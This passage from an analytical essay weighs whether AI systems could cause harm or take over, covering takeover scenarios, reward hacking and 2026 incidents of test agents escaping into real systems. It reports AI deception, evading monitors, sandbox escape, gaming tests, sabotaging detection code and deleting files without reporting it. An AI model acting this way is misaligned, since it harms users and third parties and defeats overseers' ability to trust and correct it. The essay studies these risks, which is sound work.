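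The statement doesn't name the affected methods or explain how anyone could attack them, so outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed. Prince advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common public-key methods. But the Financial Times reported that the findings don't break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

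A theoretical weakness may take too much computing to exploit, and the companies have kept their methods secret. But Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that researchers expect attacks to improve. Tsai also quotes a warning from the US National Security Agency that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read later. Upgrades cannot protect those copies. Upgrading is also slow, because people have to update or replace every affected device. As in GovAI's example of viruses and vaccines, the delay hurts defenders more than attackers.

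### Money

A stock exchange treats an order from a program as binding, so a faulty program can spend a company's money before anyone understands what is happening. On August 1, 2012, while processing 212 small customer orders, software at the American trading firm Knight Capital made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes. According to the SEC, the US stock market regulator, Knight had by then bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

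Knight's software wasn't intelligent. According to Finextra, the trouble began when programmers moved some code in 2005, and it surfaced when Knight installed new code seven years later. Automatic emails reported an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight also had no check comparing the orders leaving its system with those coming in, which would have revealed the problem almost at once.

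The "flash crash" of May 6, 2010 spread much further. An investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth more than $4 billion. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 900 in the next.

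High-speed trading firms were passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised trading volume even though few other traders wanted to buy. According to the official report by two US regulators, these firms traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds while adding only about 200 to their holdings. Because the program's rule used high volume as a sign of many willing buyers, the extra trading led it to sell faster.

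Share indices, already down more than 4% that day, fell another 5–6% in minutes, according to the official summary that TraderPlanet quotes. The program wasn't the only cause. Chilton (2010), one of the regulators' commissioners, notes in the statement *Crash Cart* that bad economic news from Europe had made the markets nervous all day.

People repaired most of this damage quickly. During the flash crash, an exchange in Chicago automatically paused trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. In *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*, Chilton called for more automatic pauses, or "deep breath mechanisms", and regulators expanded them. Investors rescued Knight, which later merged with a rival.

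Markets can also react to news about AI before any AI does damage. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin plunged during the week of the encryption warnings, although nobody had announced an attack. A US official reassured people that they didn't have to hoard food.

Both trading accidents mostly moved money between owners and destroyed little of physical value. Money matters to the argument about grounding mainly because it can pay for the other routes, as it did for the mines and the reactor in the Alzheimer's example.

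### People and companies that act on AI output

Much of the world's equipment is for hire, so software can use it to get feedback from the physical world. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment in which GPT-5 designed reactions for making a protein, Ginkgo's automated laboratory ran them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. OpenAI owned none of the laboratory equipment, and GPT-5 sent its designs to Ginkgo as files. After about 36,000 reactions in six rounds, the protein cost roughly 40% less to make than with the best previous method.

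The experiment covered only one protein, and Ginkgo's staff still prepared and loaded the materials. Contract laboratories can also refuse work. Many, but not all, companies that make DNA to order check both the customer and the sequence. These checks are a useful way to stop a dangerous project, because a model without its own laboratory needs at least one of these companies to accept the order.

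Individual workers may know even less about what they are helping with. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the team that later became METR tested whether the model could get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. A worker on the errand site TaskRabbit asked whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle. Researchers had suggested the site and passed on the messages, so GPT-4 didn't plan this independently, but a plausible excuse was enough to get a real person to help.

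The most serious example of people acting on AI output is military. Palantir's Maven system combines intelligence from many sources and helps officers choose targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. Having a person check each target for half an hour would take more than 500 hours of work in a single day.

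One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek cites press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon hadn't released its findings by late November.

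Without those findings, outsiders can't tell whether better software would have saved the children, or whether people would have made the same mistake without software. Old information about a building can mislead a human analyst too. But the case does show that an AI system can contribute to lethal decisions just by supplying information that people use, as Maven did. The US supplied the aircraft and missiles and made the decision to go to war.

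Maven also shows how quickly an institution can change. In an interview with 80,000 Hours in December 2025, Ball said the American military's problem was getting AI into its operations at all. He expected that linking all its equipment through a common system would take 15 to 20 years or more. About three months later, Maven helped choose targets without that system, which was possible because older weapons don't need AI inside them if the people who aim them use it.

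### Persuasion

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots change people's minds, which is different from whether people follow advice from a system their employer has installed. The study involved nearly 77,000 British adults. Participants discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models, then rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. The researchers compared their ratings with those of people who hadn't had a persuasive conversation.

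Conversations changed opinions roughly 40 to 50% more than a short written message did. Combining the most effective methods moved opinions by about 16 points on average. A month after one of the experiments, somewhat more than a third of the effect remained.

The most persuasive conversations contained many factual claims. Telling a model about the participant's background made it only slightly more persuasive, which counts against the common fear that AI will win people over by using personal information about them. Training a model to persuade raised its persuasive effect by up to 51%, but methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A self-improvement loop could also use such training, but it would need records of how real people responded.

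These participants were paid to talk to a chatbot, and changing a survey answer committed them to nothing. Outside an experiment, the hard part is getting people to listen. Another 2025 study, led by Zhongren Chen, took this into account and estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaign methods. But the researchers also found ordinary campaigning much easier to scale up.

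Deception can affect a person more than argument affects a voter. In early 2024, an employee at the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup joined a video call with what looked like the company's finance chief and other colleagues, all of them AI-generated fakes. The employee then made 15 transfers totaling about $25 million. Human criminals planned the fraud, which only required the employee to believe that the request came from the boss, not to change any political or other views.

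### Ball's four obstacles

Ball doubts that these routes could add up to a takeover, because he thinks a hostile superintelligence would have to overcome four obstacles:

1. It would need capital.
2. It would have to deal with complex systems that even it couldn't predict well.
3. It would have to obtain knowledge that people hide or have never written down. Ball's example is the chip manufacturer TSMC, where no single employee knows how the whole process works.
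4. It would keep running into procedures that include human oversight.

Ball bases his case on the combination of obstacles and doesn't claim that any one would be enough. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he puts the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90%, but thinks connecting it to physical systems will take a long time. For example, the US plans to keep some of its nuclear submarines in service until the 2050s. He also doubts that an AI seeking power would choose violence. He says that the most successful conquerors of modern times are companies, and that such a system would therefore do better by creating a lot of economic value.

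The documented cases partly support Ball. Maersk restored its computers, exchanges cancelled the worst trades, and HAWK's designers withdrew their method before anyone relied on it. If an AI system tried to take over, people could respond in these ways repeatedly and would become more suspicious each time. If a plan has 20 steps and each has a 10% chance of alerting someone, the chance that nobody notices is about 12%.

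But people don't always act on the problems they notice. Knight's staff received error messages before the market opened, and officials say someone ignored warnings before the strike on Minab. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company admitted it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The newsletter writer alont, in *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, responds to each of Ball's obstacles. An AI could raise capital through cryptocurrency, which doesn't require a bank's approval. Like people, it could handle complex systems without predicting them perfectly. It could get secrets by hacking, paying bribes or tricking employees. Human oversight works only if the overseers know what they are dealing with and can coordinate.

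The answer on secrets is only partly convincing. Soviet spies did get the design of the American atomic bomb, as alont mentions, and historians often estimate that this saved the Soviet Union a year or two. But the country still took four years after the war to test a bomb, and it needed its own reactors and a huge workforce to do so. Stolen knowledge is much more useful to those who already have factories. TSMC's skill would be even harder to steal because it depends on thousands of people working together.

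The four obstacles together provide less safety if the same ability can overcome several of them. If an AI had an even chance against each one and the chances were independent, it would get past all four about 6% of the time. But money can buy expertise, and an AI good at deceiving investors may also be good at deceiving inspectors. If a single ability decided all four, the chance would be 50%. The truth is presumably somewhere in between, so the combination is weaker evidence than Ball suggests.

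### Hiring or deceiving people

The older argument for AI takeover starts from an AI with no body. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence that designs molecules and emails the designs to laboratories that make them to order. It then finds one person it can pay, blackmail or fool into putting the results together. This produces a primitive molecular machine that builds better machines, after which the AI no longer needs people.

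In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalises the idea, arguing that an AI with one strong ability, such as social manipulation or hacking, could use it to get whatever else it lacks. The AI would prepare in secret, appear cooperative and act openly only once people could no longer stop it. Both arguments need human labour only at the beginning, so they don't require thousands of people to keep a secret for decades.

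Yudkowsky's version combines two different claims. The first is that an AI could get people to do physical work without their knowing what it was for. GPT-4's errand and the Arup fraud make this quite believable, and companies routinely hire people who know nothing about the final product. The second is that a small amount of such work could produce machines that replace human industry. Nobody has built anything like these machines, and Ball's point about experiments applies fully here. A laboratory would have to make and test many designs that failed, and each would take time, cost money and give someone another chance to ask questions.

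A slower version seems more plausible. An AI system could run real businesses that sell useful things, hire employees openly and buy robots as they become available. Few of these steps would look suspicious, because few would be illegal. Ball meant his observation about companies to show that violence is unlikely, but it also describes a way to gain power without being detected in the ways he relies on.

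The East India Company shows how much power an organisation can gain through hired labour. The British trading company conquered much of India with an army that had grown to around 200,000 soldiers by the early 1800s, most of them recruited in India and paid largely from Indian taxes. But it depended on their obedience, and many of them rebelled in 1857. The British government put down the rebellion and took over the company's territory the following year. An AI that ruled through hired people would have the same weakness until it could replace them, though it might be better at noticing a rebellion early.

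### Which harms need lasting control

The main difference between harms is how long an AI system, or a person using one, would need the cooperation of people and machines.

| Harm | What it requires | Lasting control of production? |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing money or wiping records | Access to a poorly defended network | No |
| Closing hospitals or ports for days | The same access, and slow repairs | No |
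| Causing a market crash | Trading access and weak safeguards | No |
| Striking the wrong building | An armed force that relies on AI output | No |
| Starting an epidemic | Skilled laboratory work, for long enough to succeed | No |
| Ruling a country through people | Continued obedience from those who run it | Indirectly |
| Replacing humans altogether | Mines, factories and power stations that run without people | Yes |

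The premise that impact requires production the AI controls is therefore false for most of this table. It fits the last row well and the row above it partly. Ball's argument is also strongest there, because institutions have far more chances to refuse during a project that takes years than during an attack that takes 45 minutes. Repairs after an attack also can't reverse any deaths.

People could also remove some of these obstacles themselves. Ball imagines a future in which a model called Claude 10 runs so much of America's critical infrastructure that it is hard to picture life without it, and says nobody knows how much harder it would then be to keep its successor under control. An AI system in that position wouldn't have to hire or deceive anyone to gain control of production, because its customers would already have given it that control. It could still need human workers, but they would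 also depend on it, and switching it off to stop an attack could do as much damage as the attack itself.

An AI that depends on people has a reason not to harm them only if its goals depend on what happens afterwards. If its goal were to run the world for centuries, it would have good reason to keep power stations working and wait until robots can replace people. It would not have that reason if it only had to reach a target within days, and neither would a person using it to cause as much destruction as possible.

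## Harm from optimisation targets that are not tied to the world

A self-improvement loop usually has a short-term target, such as a higher benchmark score, that has nothing to do with hospitals or power stations. The argument that such a loop could still do serious harm goes like this:

1. The loop needs a score to decide which changes to keep.
2. Any score that a computer can calculate leaves out some of what people care about.
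3. A loop that pushes the score far enough will sacrifice the things it leaves out.
4. Some abilities that the loop gains along the way, such as finding flaws in software, also work outside the data centre.
5. Chips, money and access to other computers help to raise almost any score.
6. So the loop could harm people even if its target refers to nothing outside the data centre.

The argument holds only if the loop gains real abilities. A loop that only learned to pass its own tests, as Reed predicts for one cut off from the economy, would waste electricity but have little power to hurt anyone. The risk of harm therefore depends largely on what happens when a system optimises a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people want. The score may rise while ability doesn't, or a capable system may ruin whatever the proxy omits.

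### Inflated scores

Suppose a loop produces 1,000 candidate models and keeps the one with the highest test score. Each score is the model's true ability plus a random error, and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of about 1.41. The best of 1,000 is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 4.6. Its likely ability is

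expected ability = score × (variance of ability)/(variance of ability + variance of error)

The two variances are equal here, so half of the winner's score is luck and its true ability is only about 2.3. The most able of the 1,000 has an ability of about 3.2, but the loop usually picks a different one.

With a million candidates, the winner would score about 6.9 and have an ability of about 3.4. The gap between score and ability is wider than with fewer candidates, but the winner's ability is also higher. Random errors therefore slow a loop's progress, but the progress is still real.

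Errors that a system can cause are much worse. Suppose one of the 1,000 candidates has found a bug in the test that adds 10 points to its score. It wins almost every time with a score of about 10, which more than doubles the loop's best score. But its average ability is zero, so the loop has chosen a model no better than one picked at random.

A system can also exploit luck. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on one of Anthropic's reports about its models, describes a model that kept measuring the same code until it got a good result, a process it called "Pure grind" in its notes.

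*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that a trained model would deviate from what its developers intended even if they specified the target perfectly, because training never produces a model that fully satisfies its target. The model's design limits what it can learn, its data cover only some situations, and the training process doesn't find the best possible settings.

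An inflated score is mostly a waste, though it can hurt people who trust it. A hospital might buy a diagnostic program because of its test results. The harm would come from the program's poor diagnoses, which better tests on real patients would reveal.

### What the target leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies the problems a system can cause when it is very good at raising its score but the score covers only some of the things people care about.

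Their example is a company that recommends content to users. The company cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. These compete for users' limited attention, so the squares of the four values can't add up to more than 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the company tells its system to maximise only revenue and engagement. The four values start at 2, 2, 6 and 6, and can't fall below zero.

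| Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, raising the score also raises the total, because the company had been neglecting revenue and engagement. Later, the total falls as the score keeps rising. Gaining the last 1% of the score lowers the total value by almost 12%, so a weak system that stopped early would have done more good than a strong one that fully optimised the score.

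The loss in this example is limited because nothing can fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a more general result. If two conditions hold, raising any fixed but incomplete score eventually makes people worse off than they were at the start, by an unlimited amount:

- pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable
- at least one of the things the score leaves out can get bad enough

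Diminishing returns are the usual reason for the first condition. A user gets less value from the tenth hour of entertainment than from the first, but loses just as much sleep.

The proof assumes that the machine can change the things its score leaves out. A loop in a sealed data centre can't reduce anyone's sleep, because it can only affect things inside the building. It can still make its code less secure or its records less accurate, which would matter once people started to use the software.

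Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study two remedies. The first is to stop the machine from changing anything its score omits, which is hard when nobody can list all those things. The second is for people to keep revising the score so it always covers what they currently care about most. They prove that this can guarantee improvement if the machine doesn't destroy resources needlessly and doesn't change the world too quickly for people to react. Recursive self-improvement makes the last condition harder to meet. If a company reviews the score once a month, a loop that works twice as fast does twice as much between reviews.

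### Cheating as practice

An AI system that improves itself without feedback from the world can still practise hacking on its own copies of programs. It would struggle to learn other skills, such as how to manipulate a parliament, so it is unlikely to become good at everything.

Cheating on tests can teach a model a dangerous skill. A test is a program, and finding a flaw in it is a lot like finding a flaw in a bank's software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software. The agent found an unknown weakness in the test, copied the original software and received a high reward. Such probing became more common during the training run, and OpenAI thinks rewarding it may have contributed to a serious break-in by a later model.

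This complicates the idea that chasing benchmarks is harmless. The agent got no better at writing software, so its score was misleading, as Reed would expect. But the training rewarded it for finding security flaws, an ability that nobody meant to teach it and that works outside the laboratory.

### Why a score can create demand for chips and money

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous if its designers were careless. The robot can't win while it is off, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. More computing power would help it find better moves, so it also has a reason to break into other machines. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used this kind of reasoning to argue for instrumental convergence. He expected very different systems to share instrumental goals such as survival, keeping the same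 final goal, and acquiring resources.

Suppose a benchmark score rises by 5 points each time a system's computing capacity doubles. A self-improvement loop with 1,000 chips needs another 1,000 for the next 5 points, then another 2,000 for the 5 after that. After ten doublings, it would have about a million chips. At one kilowatt per chip, including cooling, the chips would use about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The target is only a number in a computer, but raising it takes land, electricity and money. This could happen even if the AI were not hostile and did not act by itself, because a company that wants a higher score may buy the chips.

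One of Bostrom's examples is an AI that has to settle the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into computers to do it. When Alpöge proved the hypothesis with Claude in November 2026, ordinary data centres were enough. Bostrom's example wasn't a forecast, but the proof shows that working on a hard problem doesn't automatically lead to seizing resources. Work on a proof can also stop once the proof is correct, because more computing can't improve it in that respect, though Bostrom worried that an AI might keep checking for mistakes to remove any remaining doubt. Benchmarks are more likely to keep a self-improvement loop running, because researchers usually write a harder one when models reach the top of the old one.

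Several objections limit how widely the argument applies. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to study how an agent with randomly chosen desires would act. He found that it would tend to preserve its desires and keep its options open, but he found no similar tendency towards most of the other goals on Bostrom's list. He concluded that this kind of reasoning gives only weak support to the case for catastrophe.

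Another objection is that rewarding a system reinforces whatever it did to get the reward, but doesn't necessarily make it care about the reward itself, as Alex Turner points out in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). A model could learn to write good code out of something like habit, and then it would have no reason to seize chips to raise a score.

Even a system that does aim for a high score may do so only until its task ends. If the task ends tonight, chips that arrive next year are useless to it. Altering the recorded score may also be easier than earning a higher one, and a system that could alter it would need few resources, at least until someone tried to correct the record.

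Developers can also train an agent to seek resources by accident. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a training score can go badly wrong if it gives even a little credit for a step towards a goal. Suppose an agent earns 100 points for finishing a project, but the next project then takes 10,000 steps. Because research needs computing capacity, a well-meaning developer adds 5 points for every step at which the agent has plenty of it. Finishing projects earns an average of 0.01 points per step, while holding capacity earns 5, so the agent scores highest by acquiring chips and never finishing a project.

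The best evidence that instrumental goals can appear in practice comes from the July 2026 incident at OpenAI. Some agents turned from their own tasks to collecting access, information and login details that might help the whole group. In a test at Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 looked for money because it needed a phone number to open an account. In both cases the target was the answer to an exercise. However, the agents pursued small, immediate advantages, not anything on the scale of acquiring a power station.

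### Reward hacking from EURISKO to Claude

A system is *reward hacking* when it raises its score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. An early case comes from EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed around 1980. EURISKO used rules of thumb to make discoveries, and it could write new rules and change old ones. It gave each rule a numerical score for how valuable it had been.

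One new rule in EURISKO quickly reached almost the highest possible value, and Lenat couldn't see what made it so useful. The rule was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a promising discovery. The rules could also have changed any safeguard Lenat wrote into the ordinary code, so he put a small part of the program where they couldn't modify it.

EURISKO's rule received credit that could have gone to better rules, but it did no harm outside the program. It shows that a self-improving program can corrupt its own scoring without any understanding or intention to deceive, and that the part that keeps the score needs protection from the part that improves.

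Learning to cheat on training tasks can make modern models misbehave in other situations too. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks that they knew were vulnerable to such cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also started to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with imaginary criminals and reasoning about hiding its goals. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

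Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable did not stop it from cheating, but it reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90%. The researchers think the model otherwise learns to associate cheating with being a bad sort of system, and then acts like one in other ways. They had taught the model about cheating beforehand, so the experiment is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it would. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes a separate version of the experiment with public code, data and models, so outsiders can now study the effect.

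Cheating is common even in models with normal safety training. The UK AI Security Institute found it in all of its capability tests (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). CyberScoop reports that when users challenged the models about breaking the rules, the models admitted it was wrong less than half the time.

Reward-hacking rates vary widely between models. On December 1, 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own safety tests. Its reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated settings, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

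| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The first four figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and the last from Faisal. The spread among Google's models suggests that capable AI doesn't inevitably cheat. But even a rate of 0.8% matters when agents do most of the work. An agent with this rate would have about a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 similar tasks, assuming the tasks are independent. Real work may offer fewer opportunities to cheat than tests designed to include them.

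### Tests that reached the outside world

In 2026, several AI systems affected real websites while working on tests. In the most serious case, at OpenAI, the agents' task was to break into practice programs and retrieve hidden answers. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises. When agents got stuck, some looked for solutions elsewhere. Of the exercises the agents discussed with one another during the incident, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones.

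METR counted roughly 700 agents that directly attacked Hugging Face over six days (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). The agents reached five customer datasets, one database, some source code repositories and some internal passwords and keys. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes in its released software (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, 2026), but this doesn't prove that the agents couldn't have made any.

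The agents gained nothing from the break-in. Most of them had already found the right answer by cheating, but thought the scoring program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI says its version of the program didn't check this. So the agents attacked another company to satisfy a requirement that didn't exist, which shows that a system can do damage in pursuit of a target even when it is wrong about what the target is.

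Anthropic has identified four incidents in its own security tests. In each, Claude had to find a secret on a fictional company's computer. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but an error in the set-up had left it connected.

In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and it got into a real security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one, downloading users' data in bulk and deleting records. An unreleased model broke into accounts at unrelated organisations but stopped once it identified them as real. When Anthropic reran that part of the test, the model usually carried on.

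Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case at the AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 was deliberately given internet access and took a series of unauthorised actions.

Other incidents caused little or no known damage. Agents that appeared to come from OpenAI tried a simple attack on a US Department of Education website, but the department found no effect on its site or databases (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, describe another failed attempt on Canada's national archive. They found no case in their data of agents obtaining information that wasn't already public.

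In October, agents in another company's safety test probed a research group's website and impersonated its staff but got no private data, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. That month Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had submitted real online forms during tests and internal use. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

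None of these systems was fully isolated, so the incidents don't show that an isolated loop is dangerous. Anthropic believes its four incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. OpenAI's case is more troubling for anyone relying on isolation, because the company had tried to keep its agents off the internet and they found a way out. As a loop gets better at hacking, it also gets better at escaping, so its isolation has to improve too.

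### Small harms that people discovered

A reasonable reply is that these harms were small and people found them. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* supports this. It collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving, of which about 79% describe no real damage or a recoverable loss and 3.4% describe severe harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and an AI model sorted them, but if severe harm were common, they would probably include more of it.

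The systems' narrow aims are also reassuring. Anthropic found that Claude never tried to do anything beyond solving its exercise, work with other agents or hide evidence. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The 30% rate is still high, but developers can evidently reduce the problem without making their models less capable.

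Small harms from current systems are weaker evidence about how much harm stronger systems could do. According to CyberScoop, the AI Security Institute found that more capable models don't cheat more often, but the problem could still get worse even if the rate of cheating stays constant. Cheating on one task in 100 does limited damage if an agent can only delete files, but could be disastrous if it can shut down a bank.

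A history of small losses can also hide a large risk. METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, contains 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. Suppose 999 in 1,000 such incidents cost $1,000 each and the remaining one costs $10 billion. The average cost would be about $10 million, but a sample of 44 would have about a 96% chance of containing only $1,000 incidents. These costs are invented, and the true distribution could be much less severe, but 44 cases are too few to show whether it is.

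Incident counts also include only the incidents people have found, and some took a while to discover. In late May, one team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging unauthorised messages, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in July didn't know how significant the messages were. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, and OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until July 20.

Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of tests and found three incidents. It missed the fourth, from January, because the search left out some of the relevant records. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no others as serious. This is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic hasn't overlooked many similar cases in those records.

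However, searching will probably get harder. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage and recklessness. The monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning convinced it that the outside world was a simulation. A different system, which blocks dangerous actions as they happen, did catch the behaviour. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspectors and AI judges may not reliably spot reward hacking. Efroni plants known weaknesses in a test so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This gives accurate counts, but only for the planted weaknesses.

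Deception would make discovery even harder. In 25 of METR's 44 cases, the agent both went too far and made some attempt to conceal or mislead, so agents are not always as open as Claude was in its four incidents. METR chose the cases because they were bad, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents deceive people.

Discovering dangerous behaviour has still been useful. OpenAI quarantined the model behind most of the attack and delayed some of its largest training runs, and Anthropic added tests for the behaviour its earlier ones had missed. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. People can keep learning from dangerous behaviour if it first appears in forms they can notice and survive. The small harms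 of 2026 give some reason to hope it will, but the next could be larger.

### Faulty targets in later generations

In a self-improvement loop, a mistake in one model's target can affect its successors, because the older model may write their tests, produce their training data or choose which experiments to keep. If it rewards short answers too much, the next model may learn to leave out important warnings and then write tests that reward even shorter answers.

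A model can pass traits to another model through data that seem harmless. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues made a model prefer owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then trained a copy of the original model on those numbers. The copy named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%, although the numbers had no visible connection to owls. Misaligned behaviour spread in a similar way. The effect largely disappeared when the two models were built from different base models, but a company's successive models often have a lot in common.

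Reward hacking can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, based on six leading models, that could see a shared record of one another's work. When the record was empty and the instructions said that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% of agents cheated. After seeing another agent's cheat that had passed, 94% did. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of the agents who saw it still cheated.

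The cheating carried over to new problems. Among agents that had earlier seen a successful cheat, 70% cheated again on a different problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Agents in a self-improvement loop would naturally keep a record of what worked, so catching a cheat isn't enough if the record still shows later agents how to do it.

The same problem can affect safety research. According to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026), the Claude agents that closed 97% of the gap in Anthropic's supervision experiment also found ways to cheat on the score. If a company used such a result to supervise its next model without noticing the cheating, it would be basing that model's safeguards on a faulty measurement.

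Whether errors accumulate depends on how well people correct them. Suppose each generation adds 5 units of error to the target. With no correction, the error reaches 50 after ten generations and keeps growing. It levels off at 10 if people remove half of the existing error before each new generation, and at 50 if they remove only a tenth. A faster loop could increase the number of generations and also the error carried into each one, because people may have less time for each correction.

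A system might also preserve its target on purpose. Omohundro's argument implies that an AI with a faulty goal has a reason to build successors with the same goal, since a successor with a different goal would be less useful to the AI. But the AI would face the same problem as its developers, because it would have to make sure that a more capable system did what it wanted. An AI that understood this might prefer not to build a successor.

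So far, developers have reversed at least some faults. Anthropic checked its models since Claude 4 for the self-serving reasoning behind the Mythos 5 incident and found that it had generally become less common. More training on good behaviour reduced it further. Mythos 5 regressed despite this trend, and people noticed only after it had broken into real systems.

Isolation would make some of these errors harder to notice. Tests inside a sealed loop can show that its code runs slowly, but not that its target leaves out something users need. Suppose the loop removes error messages because printing them takes time. Its tests run faster, and every later generation copies the change. Hospital staff using the software might complain within a day, but a sealed loop could build on the mistake for twenty generations before anyone outside saw the result.
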